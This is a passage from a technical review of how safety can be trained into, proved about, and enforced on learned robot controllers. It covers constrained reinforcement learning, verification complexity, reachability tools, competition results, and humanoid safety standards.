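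A limit on single actions cannot express a requirement like "fall in at most 1% of rollouts". Constrained reinforcement learning adds such a requirement to the goal and searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) did this for neural networks with thousands of parameters on simulated walking tasks. Its constraints apply to expected costs, which are averages, so a policy can meet them and still have an occasional very bad run.

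Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to the probability of staying safe throughout a rollout. Let V be a measure of violation that is zero or negative when the policy meets the constraint. Each round of training runs the current policy N times, estimates V, and estimates how the reward and V would change if the parameters changed. The algorithm then picks the change ξ that is closest to the one that would improve the reward fastest, subject to

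αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0

Here ∇V·ξ is the rate at which V would rise, α and β are positive settings, and the last term leaves room for error when the change is large. With α = 1 and V = −0.2, the policy meets the constraint with some margin, and an update may raise V at a rate of at most 0.2. With V = +0.1, the policy breaks the constraint, and the update must reduce V at a rate of at least 0.1.

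Mestres and colleagues proved that if the initial policy is safe, then with high probability the violation stays below a small limit for the whole of training. That limit depends on any systematic error in the estimates, plus a sampling error that shrinks as N grows. If the initial policy is unsafe, the violation decays towards the same limit. This is a real guarantee about training before it starts, but it can require enormous numbers of rollouts. For a network with d parameters, one of the conditions is

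N ≥ 2dB² · ln(4d/δ)/ε²

where B bounds the contribution of any one rollout to each component of the estimated gradient ∇V, ε is the tolerated sampling error, and δ is the permitted probability of failure per update. For a fairly small network with d = 100,000, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, each update would take about 490 million rollouts.

The experiments used far less data than the theory requires. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to squat with its base at least 40 cm above the ground and to crawl with its base and head at most 20 cm above it. The standard algorithm, PPO, violated both limits when trained on the same reward. The constrained policies then ran on the physical humanoid without further training, and another constrained policy steered a small drone around moving obstacles. Adding a penalty for unsafe states to PPO worked about as well on the squatting task, but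 only if the penalty had the right weight, which nobody knew beforehand.

Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of rollouts and the size of the updates, and that they have no tight bounds on the systematic errors. The robots' good behaviour is therefore experimental evidence for the method, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The probability in the theorem also refers to the training conditions, and these robots were trained in a simulator.

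Constraining training with a yes-or-no safety verdict on each rollout tended to stall learning, so the team instead limited the average number of unsafe moments per rollout. If that average is at most 0.01, at most 1% of rollouts can contain an unsafe moment. This limit is stricter than necessary, because a policy with 50 unsafe moments in one rollout out of 1,000 averages 0.05 and fails, even though 99.9% of its rollouts are safe.

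### Goals in temporal logic

Instead of designing a reward by hand, engineers can write a specification in temporal logic and derive the reward from it. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, which has to meet this specification:

□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B

The square means "always", the diamond "eventually", ∧ "and", ⇒ "implies" and ¬ "not". O₁ and O₂ are true when the robot is in the first or second office, C when it is in the conference room, and B when it is in the break room. "Always eventually O₁" means that at every moment a visit to the first office is still to come, so the robot must keep returning there for ever. The full formula requires the robot to keep visiting both offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and go to the break room at least once.

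A reward for being in an office would not be enough, because the robot could stay in the first office and collect the reward indefinitely. The usual solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine with a few internal states. In this case, the automaton changes state when the robot visits the first office and returns to its starting state when the robot then visits the second. The policy receives the automaton's state along with its observations, so it has a record of which office comes next, and it earns a reward each time the automaton completes a cycle.

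The translation itself can go wrong. Manganaris and colleagues report that the first rewards of this kind, from 2014, performed well in practice, but later work showed that for some environments and goals, no reward based on that type of automaton leads to the best policy. Researchers have since moved to other types of automaton.

Even with a correct translation, learning can guarantee only limited results. An algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, after a finite number of interactions, it produces a nearly optimal policy with high probability, whatever the environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that, for linear temporal logic (LTL), the notation used above, this is possible only when a known, finite number of steps is always enough to determine whether a formula is satisfied. This excludes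 "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the danger zone" when they have no time limit.

Their argument uses two environments that look alike. Imagine a robot in front of two unmarked buttons. One opens the door to the goal and the other locks it for good, but each press works only with probability p and otherwise does nothing. If the robot sees no effect in N presses, it can only guess which button is which. With p = 0.001, that happens in about 37% of cases after 1,000 presses. To keep the probability of a bad policy below δ, an algorithm needs at least

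N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 0.1 this is 1,609 presses if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be as small as one likes, no finite number is enough for every case.

A time limit removes the difficulty. If the door must open within 100 presses and p is one in a million, even the right button succeeds in only about one in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by only about 0.01 percentage points. Without a time limit, the same mistake lowers the chance of eventual success from 1 to 0. The cup arm's 30-second delivery requirement is therefore learnable, and so is its speed rule if it applies to one rollout of fixed length. But the theory assumes a finite number of states, and its bound on the data needed grows with that number. For an arm that uses cameras, the number of possible images is so large that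 the guarantee has little practical value.

The result does not mean that training will fail in any particular building, and Yang and colleagues list several ways round it. An algorithm can report the best guarantee it has found, though that guarantee may be useless. Somebody may know a minimum value for p, which limits how much a robot can miss. Or the goal can change so that later events count for less. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, an event 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so a finite run determines nearly all of the result. But under such a goal, even a robot trained never to collide has little reason to avoid a collision far in the future.

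Two later papers made such replies precise. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm with a guarantee for the original formulas, but the algorithm needs an extra number describing how quickly the environment allows the goal to be achieved. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that learning is possible whenever a procedure can approximate the goal's value more and more closely. Unlimited "eventually" and "always" do not meet this condition.

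### Training a policy with its certificate

Another approach trains the policy together with a certificate, a mathematical function whose properties prove that the system stays safe or settles down. Suppose the gripper moves towards the edge of a table 0.5 m away and can brake at 2 m/s². If x is the distance it has covered and v its speed, then

B = x + v²/4 − 0.5

compares its stopping point with the edge, because v²/4 is its braking distance in metres. At x = 0.40 and v = 0.4, B is −0.06, so the gripper could still stop 6 cm short. A policy that always brakes fully when B reaches zero never goes over the edge. Such a function is called a barrier function.

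For a complicated robot nobody knows a suitable formula, so a second network learns one while the first learns the policy. The learned function must be negative at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones, and the policy's actions must never take it from negative to positive. The training algorithm samples many states, adds a penalty wherever the function breaks one of these rules, and adjusts both networks to reduce the penalty.

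A penalty of zero on the sampled states proves nothing about the states between them. Manganaris and colleagues add that the second network may not be able to represent a valid certificate. A separate program therefore has to check the result, and any counterexample it finds can be used in further training. *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) describes a loop of this kind, in which a learner proposed a policy and a verifier either accepted it or returned a counterexample. A more complex controller supplied the demonstrations. The accepted policies were simple formulas that ran many orders of magnitude faster than that controller.

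With such a loop, the makers can promise beforehand to use only a policy that has passed the check, but they cannot say what that policy will be or whether the loop will ever produce one.

### A bound for new environments

The methods so far give little information about how well a policy will do in environments it was not trained in. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) derives a bound for this case. An environment here means everything relevant outside the robot, such as the arrangement of obstacles or the object to grasp. Each rollout has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

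The engineers first choose a prior, a probability distribution over possible policies, without looking at the training environments. They then collect N environments and use them to train a new distribution over policies. The robot draws its policy at random from the result. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true cost ≤ observed cost + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

The observed cost is the average over the training environments, and the true cost is the average over all environments of the same kind. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution away from the prior. For example, KL is 10 if the prior is spread evenly over about 22,000 policies and training settles on one of them.

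If N = 1,000, KL = 10 and δ = 0.01, then ln(2√N/δ) is about 8.75, and the bound adds √((10 + 8.75)/2,000) ≈ 0.097, or about 9.7 percentage points. If the robot collided in 5% of the training runs, its true collision rate is therefore at most 14.7%. There is at most a 1% chance that the 1,000 environments were unrepresentative enough for this bound to fail. With 10,000 environments and the same KL, the addition falls to 3.2 points.

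If the engineers fix N and δ and stop training before KL exceeds 10, they know before training that the gap will be at most 9.7 points, although they do not yet know the observed cost. But large networks can move far from any prior. With KL = 1,000 and 1,000 environments, the bound adds 71 points and is nearly useless. Training can account for this by minimising the whole right-hand side of the inequality, as Majumdar and colleagues did. *PAC-DP* (2026) builds a similar term into the training of diffusion policies.

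Using a slightly tighter version of the bound, Majumdar and colleagues guaranteed that a simulated ground robot trained in 1,000 environments would avoid collisions in at least 87.9% of new ones on average. For a simulated arm trained on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed rate of successful grasps was 70.6%. A small drone had a guarantee of 88.6% from simulated training and then succeeded in 18 of 20 physical trials.

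The bound is on an average, so a 14% collision rate might mean that the robot collides occasionally in every home, or every time in the 14% of homes with glass doors. The average is also taken over policies drawn from the trained distribution, whereas a buyer gets only one. The bound is also only as useful as the scoring behind it. If a judge like Robometer did the scoring, the bound would limit the rate of low scores, and choosing the wrong drawer could still count as a success.

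Above all, the new environments must come from the same distribution as the training environments, and each must be drawn independently. A thousand layouts of one kitchen, for example, would not count as a thousand independent samples. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, also treats the way the data were generated as central to any such guarantee. The drone's guarantee strictly covers only environments like those in its simulator, and its physical trials took place inside a netted area. Majumdar and colleagues also derived a version for environments from a different distribution, but it requires a numerical limit on how much the two distributions differ. The maker of a household robot would have to know that limit before seeing its customers' homes.

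## What can be proved about a trained controller?

Engineers know every parameter of a frozen policy, so a program can analyse what the policy might do without running the robot. Verification means proving that every behaviour possible under stated assumptions meets a specification. It is much stronger than testing, which covers only the runs actually carried out. Two mathematical results explain why such proofs are difficult in general, but tools can still settle many particular cases.

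### Checking a network in isolation

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Each neuron adds up fixed multiples of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the ReLU to the total. An input-output property of such a network might be that the commanded speed is at most 0.25 m/s whenever the nearest person is less than 50 cm away. To check it, a program has to find out whether any permitted input produces a forbidden output.

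Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this problem is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer comes with a hint that lets a computer confirm it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here "yes" means that a forbidden output is possible, and the hint is a list of which ReLUs are active, meaning that their input is positive. Once the list is fixed, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to linear formulas. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then find an input that matches the list and produces a forbidden output, or show that none exists. Without the hint, a computer may have to search through the possible lists, whose number doubles with every ReLU and reaches about 2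 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 of them.

"Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. To show this, Sälzer and Lange translated a kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a set of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

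1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

The result is 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 in every other case. When a network adds up the results for 40 clauses, the puzzle has a solution exactly when the network can output 40. The inputs must not take values in between, such as 0.5, so the network also computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

for each input x. This is zero only if x is 0 or 1, and the property requires it to be zero. A program that could check every network in polynomial time would therefore solve every such puzzle in polynomial time, and with it every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a program that does this, and nobody has shown that none exists. Katz and colleagues had published a similar argument in 2017, but their device for excluding the values in between let some of them through.

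The problem is still NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so an actual network may be much easier to verify. For example, if a ReLU is positive for every permitted input, a tool doesn't need to consider the case in which that ReLU is inactive.

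### Why no program can decide every closed loop

A robot's network runs in a closed loop with the robot's body and surroundings. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that no program can always determine whether such a loop will ever enter a given set of states, even if the network's output simply becomes the next state.

The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 unless the counter is zero, or jump to another line if the counter is zero. The last line stops the machine. Mathematicians have long known that no program can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

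A network with three inputs can carry out one step of this machine. The inputs are the current line number p and the counters c and d. The network first has to recognise which line it is on. One formula that does this for line ℓ is

a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2 · ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

which equals 1 if p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number. If line ℓ adds 1 to the first counter, the network replaces c by c + a and p by p + a. If it subtracts 1, the new counter is ReLU(c − a). For a jump to line m when c is zero, the network computes b = ReLU(a − c), which is 1 only if the machine is on line ℓ and c is zero. The new line number is then p + a + (m − ℓ − 1) · b. The network evaluates the formulas for all lines at every step, but only those for the current line change anything.

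Running this network in a loop simulates the two-counter machine. No program can always determine whether the loop ever reaches the last line, because it could then determine whether any two-counter machine stops, which is impossible. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state are enough for the construction.

The result applies to runs of unlimited length, and it rules out only a method that works for every system. For a fixed number of steps, a program can chain together one copy of the network per step. Fifty steps with a 100-neuron network make one network of 5,000 neurons, and if the plant's equations are linear, checking it is again the NP-complete problem. Schilling and Zimmermann also showed that, for a class of plants that includes some models of cruise control, a program can confirm every case in which the loop reaches the given states. It checks runs of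 one step, then two, then three, and eventually finds a dangerous run if there is one. If the system is safe, the search may never end.

### Following all the states at once

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and calculates every state the system can reach from them. The exact reachable set usually has a complicated shape, so tools enclose it in a larger, simpler one. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the analysis is inconclusive, because the unsafe state may lie outside the exact set.

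Suppose that x is a robot's distance from a wall in metres, and that it starts somewhere between 1 and 2. At each step the controller outputs u = −ReLU(x), and the robot moves according to

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u

For a positive x this halves the distance, so the robot never reaches the wall. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, records only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. At the first step x lies in [1, 2] and u in [−2, −1]. The smallest sum is 1 − 1 = 0 and the largest is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Repeating the calculation gives:

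| Step | Plain intervals | True reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | [−0.75, 1.5] | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 3 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [0.125, 0.25] |

After two steps the method can no longer rule out a collision, and the lower limit then falls by another 0.75 at every step. The error arises because the method combines values that cannot occur together. It calculates the lower limit at step 1 from x = 1 and u = −2, but the controller outputs −2 only when x = 2.

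Keeping a formula for u in terms of x solves this problem. When x is between 1 and 2, the ReLU copies its input, so u = −x and the next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. Its exact range is [0.5, 1]. This range is still positive, so the same formula applies at the next step and gives 0.25x, with range [0.25, 0.5].

If the range includes zero, no single line describes the ReLU, but two lines can enclose it. For x between −1 and 2,

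αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line limits the next state, x − 0.5 · ReLU(x), to at least −1. With α = 0 the lower line limits it to at most 2, and with α = 1 to at most 1. The true range is [−1, 1], so the second choice is exact, whereas plain intervals give [−2, 2]. CROWN, a widely used method, passes such lines through a network layer by layer, and its extension α-CROWN searches for good slopes.

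In larger networks the lines usually give bounds that are looser than necessary, and a tool can then split the problem. If it treats the ranges [−1, 0] and [0, 2] separately, the ReLU is exactly linear in each. This technique, called branch and bound, can also split on whether a ReLU inside the network is active. Every split creates more cases, so the splits have to be chosen well. For a physical robot, the tool must also enclose the movement between decisions, typically with a polynomial and a bound on its error.

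### Certificates for unlimited time

Reachability analysis covers a limited number of steps, but a barrier certificate can prove safety for all of them by reasoning about just one. For the robot near the wall, let B(x) = −x, and call a state unsafe if x is negative. B is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. If B is not positive now, x is at least 0, so the next state, 0.5x, is also at least 0 and B is still not positive. The robot therefore never passes the wall. The braking formula for the gripper at the table edge is also a barrier certificate. These proofs are consistent with Schilling and Zimmermann's result, because no method can find such a function for every safe system.

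A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at its target state. It is zero there, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the same robot, V(x) = x² works if x is positive, because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value. A robot that starts 2 m away is less than 1 cm from the wall after eight steps. If x is negative, the controller outputs zero and the robot stays where it is, so V does not shrink. The proof therefore covers only starting states at or above zero. A system's region of attraction is the set of states from which it settles at its target.

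A counterexample-guided search, like the one Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used for policies, can also look for certificates for more complicated systems. Suppose a program tries barriers of the form B(x) = c − x, starting with c = 1. A verifier finds that x = 1 satisfies the condition but leads to 0.5, which does not. The program could then lower c just enough to include 0.5, but the verifier finds that 0.5 leads to 0.25. If the program always makes the smallest correction, c keeps halving and never reaches 0, the only value that works, so the search never ends. A better search would try 0 directly.

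Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, another approach that Manganaris and colleagues list among those relevant to learned controllers, calculates how safe each state is if the robot acts as well as possible. Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, for example the distance to the edge of a table. The method looks for a function V that satisfies

V(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) }

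where u is the robot's action and w is a disturbance such as a gust or a push. V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot always chooses the best action and the disturbance is always the worst. A negative value means that no policy can guarantee safety from that state. To assess a particular trained policy, engineers drop the maximum and insert the policy's own action.

For the gripper that has travelled a distance x towards the table edge and is now moving at speed v, the result is V = 0.5 − x − v²/4, which is the braking formula with its sign reversed. If the brakes might deliver only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the last term becomes v²/3. A gripper at x = 0.40 m with v = 0.4 m/s then has a margin of 4.7 cm instead of 6 cm.

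Most robots have no such formula, so the standard method calculates V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, but the 12 variables that describe a drone's movement need 10²⁴. Researchers therefore train networks to approximate V, but they then have to verify those networks too.

### The cruise-control test

The annual ARCH-COMP exercise shows how well these methods work on neural controllers in a closed loop. In 2026 four tools were tried on 12 benchmarks, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026). One benchmark is a cruise control whose network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds the network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference between the two cars' speeds, and it outputs an acceleration command.

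The car starts at a position between 10 and 11 m with a speed between 30 and 30.2 m/s. The car in front starts between 90 and 110 m, at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². For the next 5 seconds the distance between them must stay at or above

10 + 1.4 · v

where v is the following car's speed. At 30 m/s this is 52 m, and the initial gap is between 79 and 100 m. A simulation tries one combination of starting values at a time. The tools have to cover all of them, through 50 successive decisions of the network.

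All four tools proved that the distance stays sufficient. JuliaReach needed 0.5 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. The fourth, immrax, took only 0.12 seconds, but it assumed that the network updates its command continuously. The other tasks varied much more:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone reaches a height and stays there | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided |
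| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Aeroplane stays within limits | Violated, 7 s | Violated, 6 s | Violated, 2 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Undecided |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, set-based training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docks below a speed limit | Undecided | No result | Undecided |
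| Cart balances a pole | Smaller starting set only, 227 s | Undecided | No result |

A controller may still be safe when the result is "undecided". Simulations of the drone looked correct, but JuliaReach could prove its behaviour only after narrowing each starting range to a hundredth of its width. CROWN-Reach proved it for the full ranges by splitting them into 1,024 pieces, which accounts for most of its 58-minute running time. Showing a violation is easier, because one bad run is enough. For the aeroplane, JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of every variable and found a violation within seven controller decisions.

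The way a controller is trained can make a later proof easier. The two controllers for the obstacle task have the same structure, but developers trained one on single states and the other on sets of nearby states. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. A laboratory that needs a proof can therefore choose a training method that makes verification easier, though it still has to run the verifier afterwards.

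Docking and the cart with a pole remained unsolved in their full form. The docking problem has simple equations of motion and a controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft through a square root, which the tools handle poorly. JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting speeds. The cart's controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in a 10-second run, so small overestimates can accumulate. CORA's proof for the cart covers 40% of the starting range for each of the four state variables, or about 2.6% of the original set.

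In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the specification allows a pilot several possible accelerations after each instruction, but the tools considered only one fixed rule for choosing among them at a time. When the pilot always chose the middle value, the aircraft stayed a safe distance apart for two of the four starting climb rates and came too close for the other two. When the pilot always chose the value that brought the aircraft closer together, only one of the four climb rates was safe. A violation under either rule proves that the controller can fail at that climb rate, but the safe results do not cover a pilot who switches between rules.

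The networks in ARCH-COMP have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Between 2025 and 2026 the set of solved problems hardly changed, but some proofs became faster. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14. VLA models have billions of parameters and take camera images as input, which puts them far beyond this range, although engineers may be able to verify a small part of one.

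### Larger networks without a loop

Tools can handle much larger networks when the analysis leaves out how a network's output changes its next input. The annual competition VNN-COMP tests this ability, with questions such as whether a small change to an image can alter its classification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU and settled 2,575 cases in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. The 2026 edition had more benchmarks, so the higher total does not directly measure progress.

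Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 cases. This suggests that the labour of writing a verifier is becoming less of an obstacle. It also makes independent checks on verifiers more important.

Progress is clearer on an older benchmark of 186 questions about ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

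The competition results also cover cersyve, a benchmark of learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combines the certificate with the policy and the equations of motion, so a tool can check the certificate's conditions over the whole permitted state space. Three tools settled all 12 cases, finding six certificates valid and six invalid. The networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but the valid certificates prove safety for the closed loop over unlimited time.

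Image networks are harder to verify. The best tool settled 38 of 60 deliberately difficult questions about image classifiers. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but a question about such a network can be very narrow. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much further than that between consecutive images.

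Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, and one for the winner. Some benchmarks include problems with known answers to expose such errors. One benchmark turns 3-SAT puzzles, 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable, into ReLU networks, much as Sälzer and Lange did in their proof. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

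A subtler problem is that many verifiers model arithmetic as exact, whereas the robot's computer rounds. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software and the type of processor used to check counterexamples. This makes the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer can still depend on how a computer does the arithmetic in cases very close to the limit. A specification with some margin, such as a speed limit slightly below the dangerous speed, avoids most of these cases.

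### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a robot is a proof about the equations that model it. In the single-pendulum task of ARCH-COMP, a network has to bring a tilted pendulum close enough to upright within half a second and keep it there for another half. Three tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved that the network does this, but immrax found that it does not. The results differ because the immrax analysis had the network adjusting the force continuously, while the others had it adjusting the force every 0.05 seconds, as the task prescribes. Both results can be correct for their own models, so anyone who relies on such a proof must know how often the real controller acts.

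The same task sets friction to zero and gravity to 1. In ordinary units that is about a tenth of gravity on Earth, so the proof would not apply to a pendulum in a laboratory. That is acceptable for a benchmark meant to compare tools, but the maker of a real robot has to measure such quantities and show that the model is close enough. Sometimes the model is also learned. A VNN-COMP benchmark on drone stability replaces the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them. A proof of stability then holds for the learned model, and the difference between that model and the drone needs a separate bound.

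Even a very small error in the model can matter. Suppose that the robot near the wall drifts by 1 mm towards the wall at every step, so that

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u − 0.001

A robot that starts at 1 m crosses zero at the ninth step. From then on the controller's input is negative, so it outputs zero and the drift continues. A thousand steps later the robot is about a metre past the point it was certified never to cross. The proof was valid, but it assumed that there was no drift.

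The usual remedy is to put the error into the model as a disturbance and prove safety for every value the error may take. One ARCH-COMP task, a simple model of a car, includes an error of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration, and three tools verified it in 7 to 11 seconds. A wider error range would describe a real car better, but it would enlarge the reachable set and make the proof harder. If the range is too wide, the property may no longer be true.

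Controllers that use cameras are harder to verify, because no equation describes all the images a camera could record in a kitchen or on a runway. Researchers have tried using a neural network to generate the images. One benchmark, based on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, joins such a generator to the controller. The combined network takes as inputs the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A tool can then check the controller for every image the generator can produce within chosen ranges of these inputs. The proof covers only those images, so it excludes snow if the generator never produces it.

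The specification can be incomplete even if the model is accurate. The cruise-control proof assumes that the car in front brakes with a command of −2 m/s², but an emergency stop can be several times as hard. The proof also covers only 5 seconds and two cars. A controller would still meet the specification if it braked so sharply that a third car hit its own car from behind.

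## How can a robot run by a large model be kept within bounds?

VLA models are far too large for the tools that verify small controllers. Those tools also require a formula that defines the dangerous inputs. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out the images in which a hand is within 50 cm of the gripper. Engineers therefore leave the large model unverified and limit the robot with something smaller that they can check, such as a brake circuit, a set of rules or a second network. This works only if the smaller part can measure the danger and act in time.

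### Safety functions outside the policy

Makers of industrial robots have long worked this way. An emergency stop halts the machine when somebody presses a button. A speed limiter stops the arm if its measured speed exceeds a maximum. Separation monitoring stops the arm when a person comes too close. These functions usually run on dedicated hardware, so an inspector can certify them without analysing the policy.

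The distance at which the arm must begin to stop follows from a short sum:

d = v_p · (t_r + t_b) + v_a · t_r + b

Here v_p is the person's speed, v_a the arm's speed, t_r the time the system takes to react, t_b the time the arm takes to brake, and b the distance it covers while braking. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. The arm moves at 1 m/s, and the system reacts in 0.1 seconds. The arm then brakes for 0.3 seconds over 15 cm. The person covers 64 cm in that time and the arm 25 cm, so the system must start to react when they are at least 89 cm apart. Like the earlier bound for the cup arm, this distance does not depend on the policy, but an arm that stops whenever somebody comes that close will get little done in a busy kitchen.

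ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the current edition of Part 1, which covers the robot itself, in February 2025. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years. It states explicitly the requirements for functional safety that were previously implied. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control function, such as separation monitoring, working when needed. The revision also includes the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document.

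### Robots that fall when they stop

A humanoid on two legs falls when its power fails, unlike a robot arm bolted to a table. If the humanoid's centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor and it tips like a rigid pole, a tilt of one degree grows to about 14 degrees within a second, and the robot hits the floor about 0.6 seconds later. A 1.7 m robot falling this way can strike somebody standing 1.5 m away. A real robot without power would partly fold at the joints, which shortens its reach but makes the fall harder to predict.

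Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of Digit, the American company's humanoid, that had an external safety controller. When communication with that controller failed, the robot fell, so the safety device had itself created a new danger. The company then put a dedicated safety computer on board, which can step in if the main control software makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling over, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. Even so, the company kept these robots behind physical barriers.

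In September 2026, Agility unveiled a successor, Digit 5, designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot stops, or sits down if necessary, when people are close. Sitting lowers its centre of mass, so it has less far to fall. According to the article, humanoids with legs are still less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels. Digit 5 also uses AI algorithms to detect people, so its safety function depends partly on a learned component, which is harder to certify than a brake circuit.

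No finished international standard covers these machines yet. The engineering association IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards were written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without control. According to the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

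ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, several stages short of publication. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in about mid-2028. In December 2026, Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* still described the standards for humanoids as under development. One research firm expected more than 50,000 humanoids to ship that year.

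The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home. In China, a separate draft guideline aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). Research has not filled the gap in standards for home humanoids either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

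### A small network between the model and the motors

A conventional safety function can only stop a robot or slow it down, while a shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones with better ones. However, a shield that often overrules the policy may keep the robot from finishing its task, and the robot's makers would like to know in advance how often that will happen.

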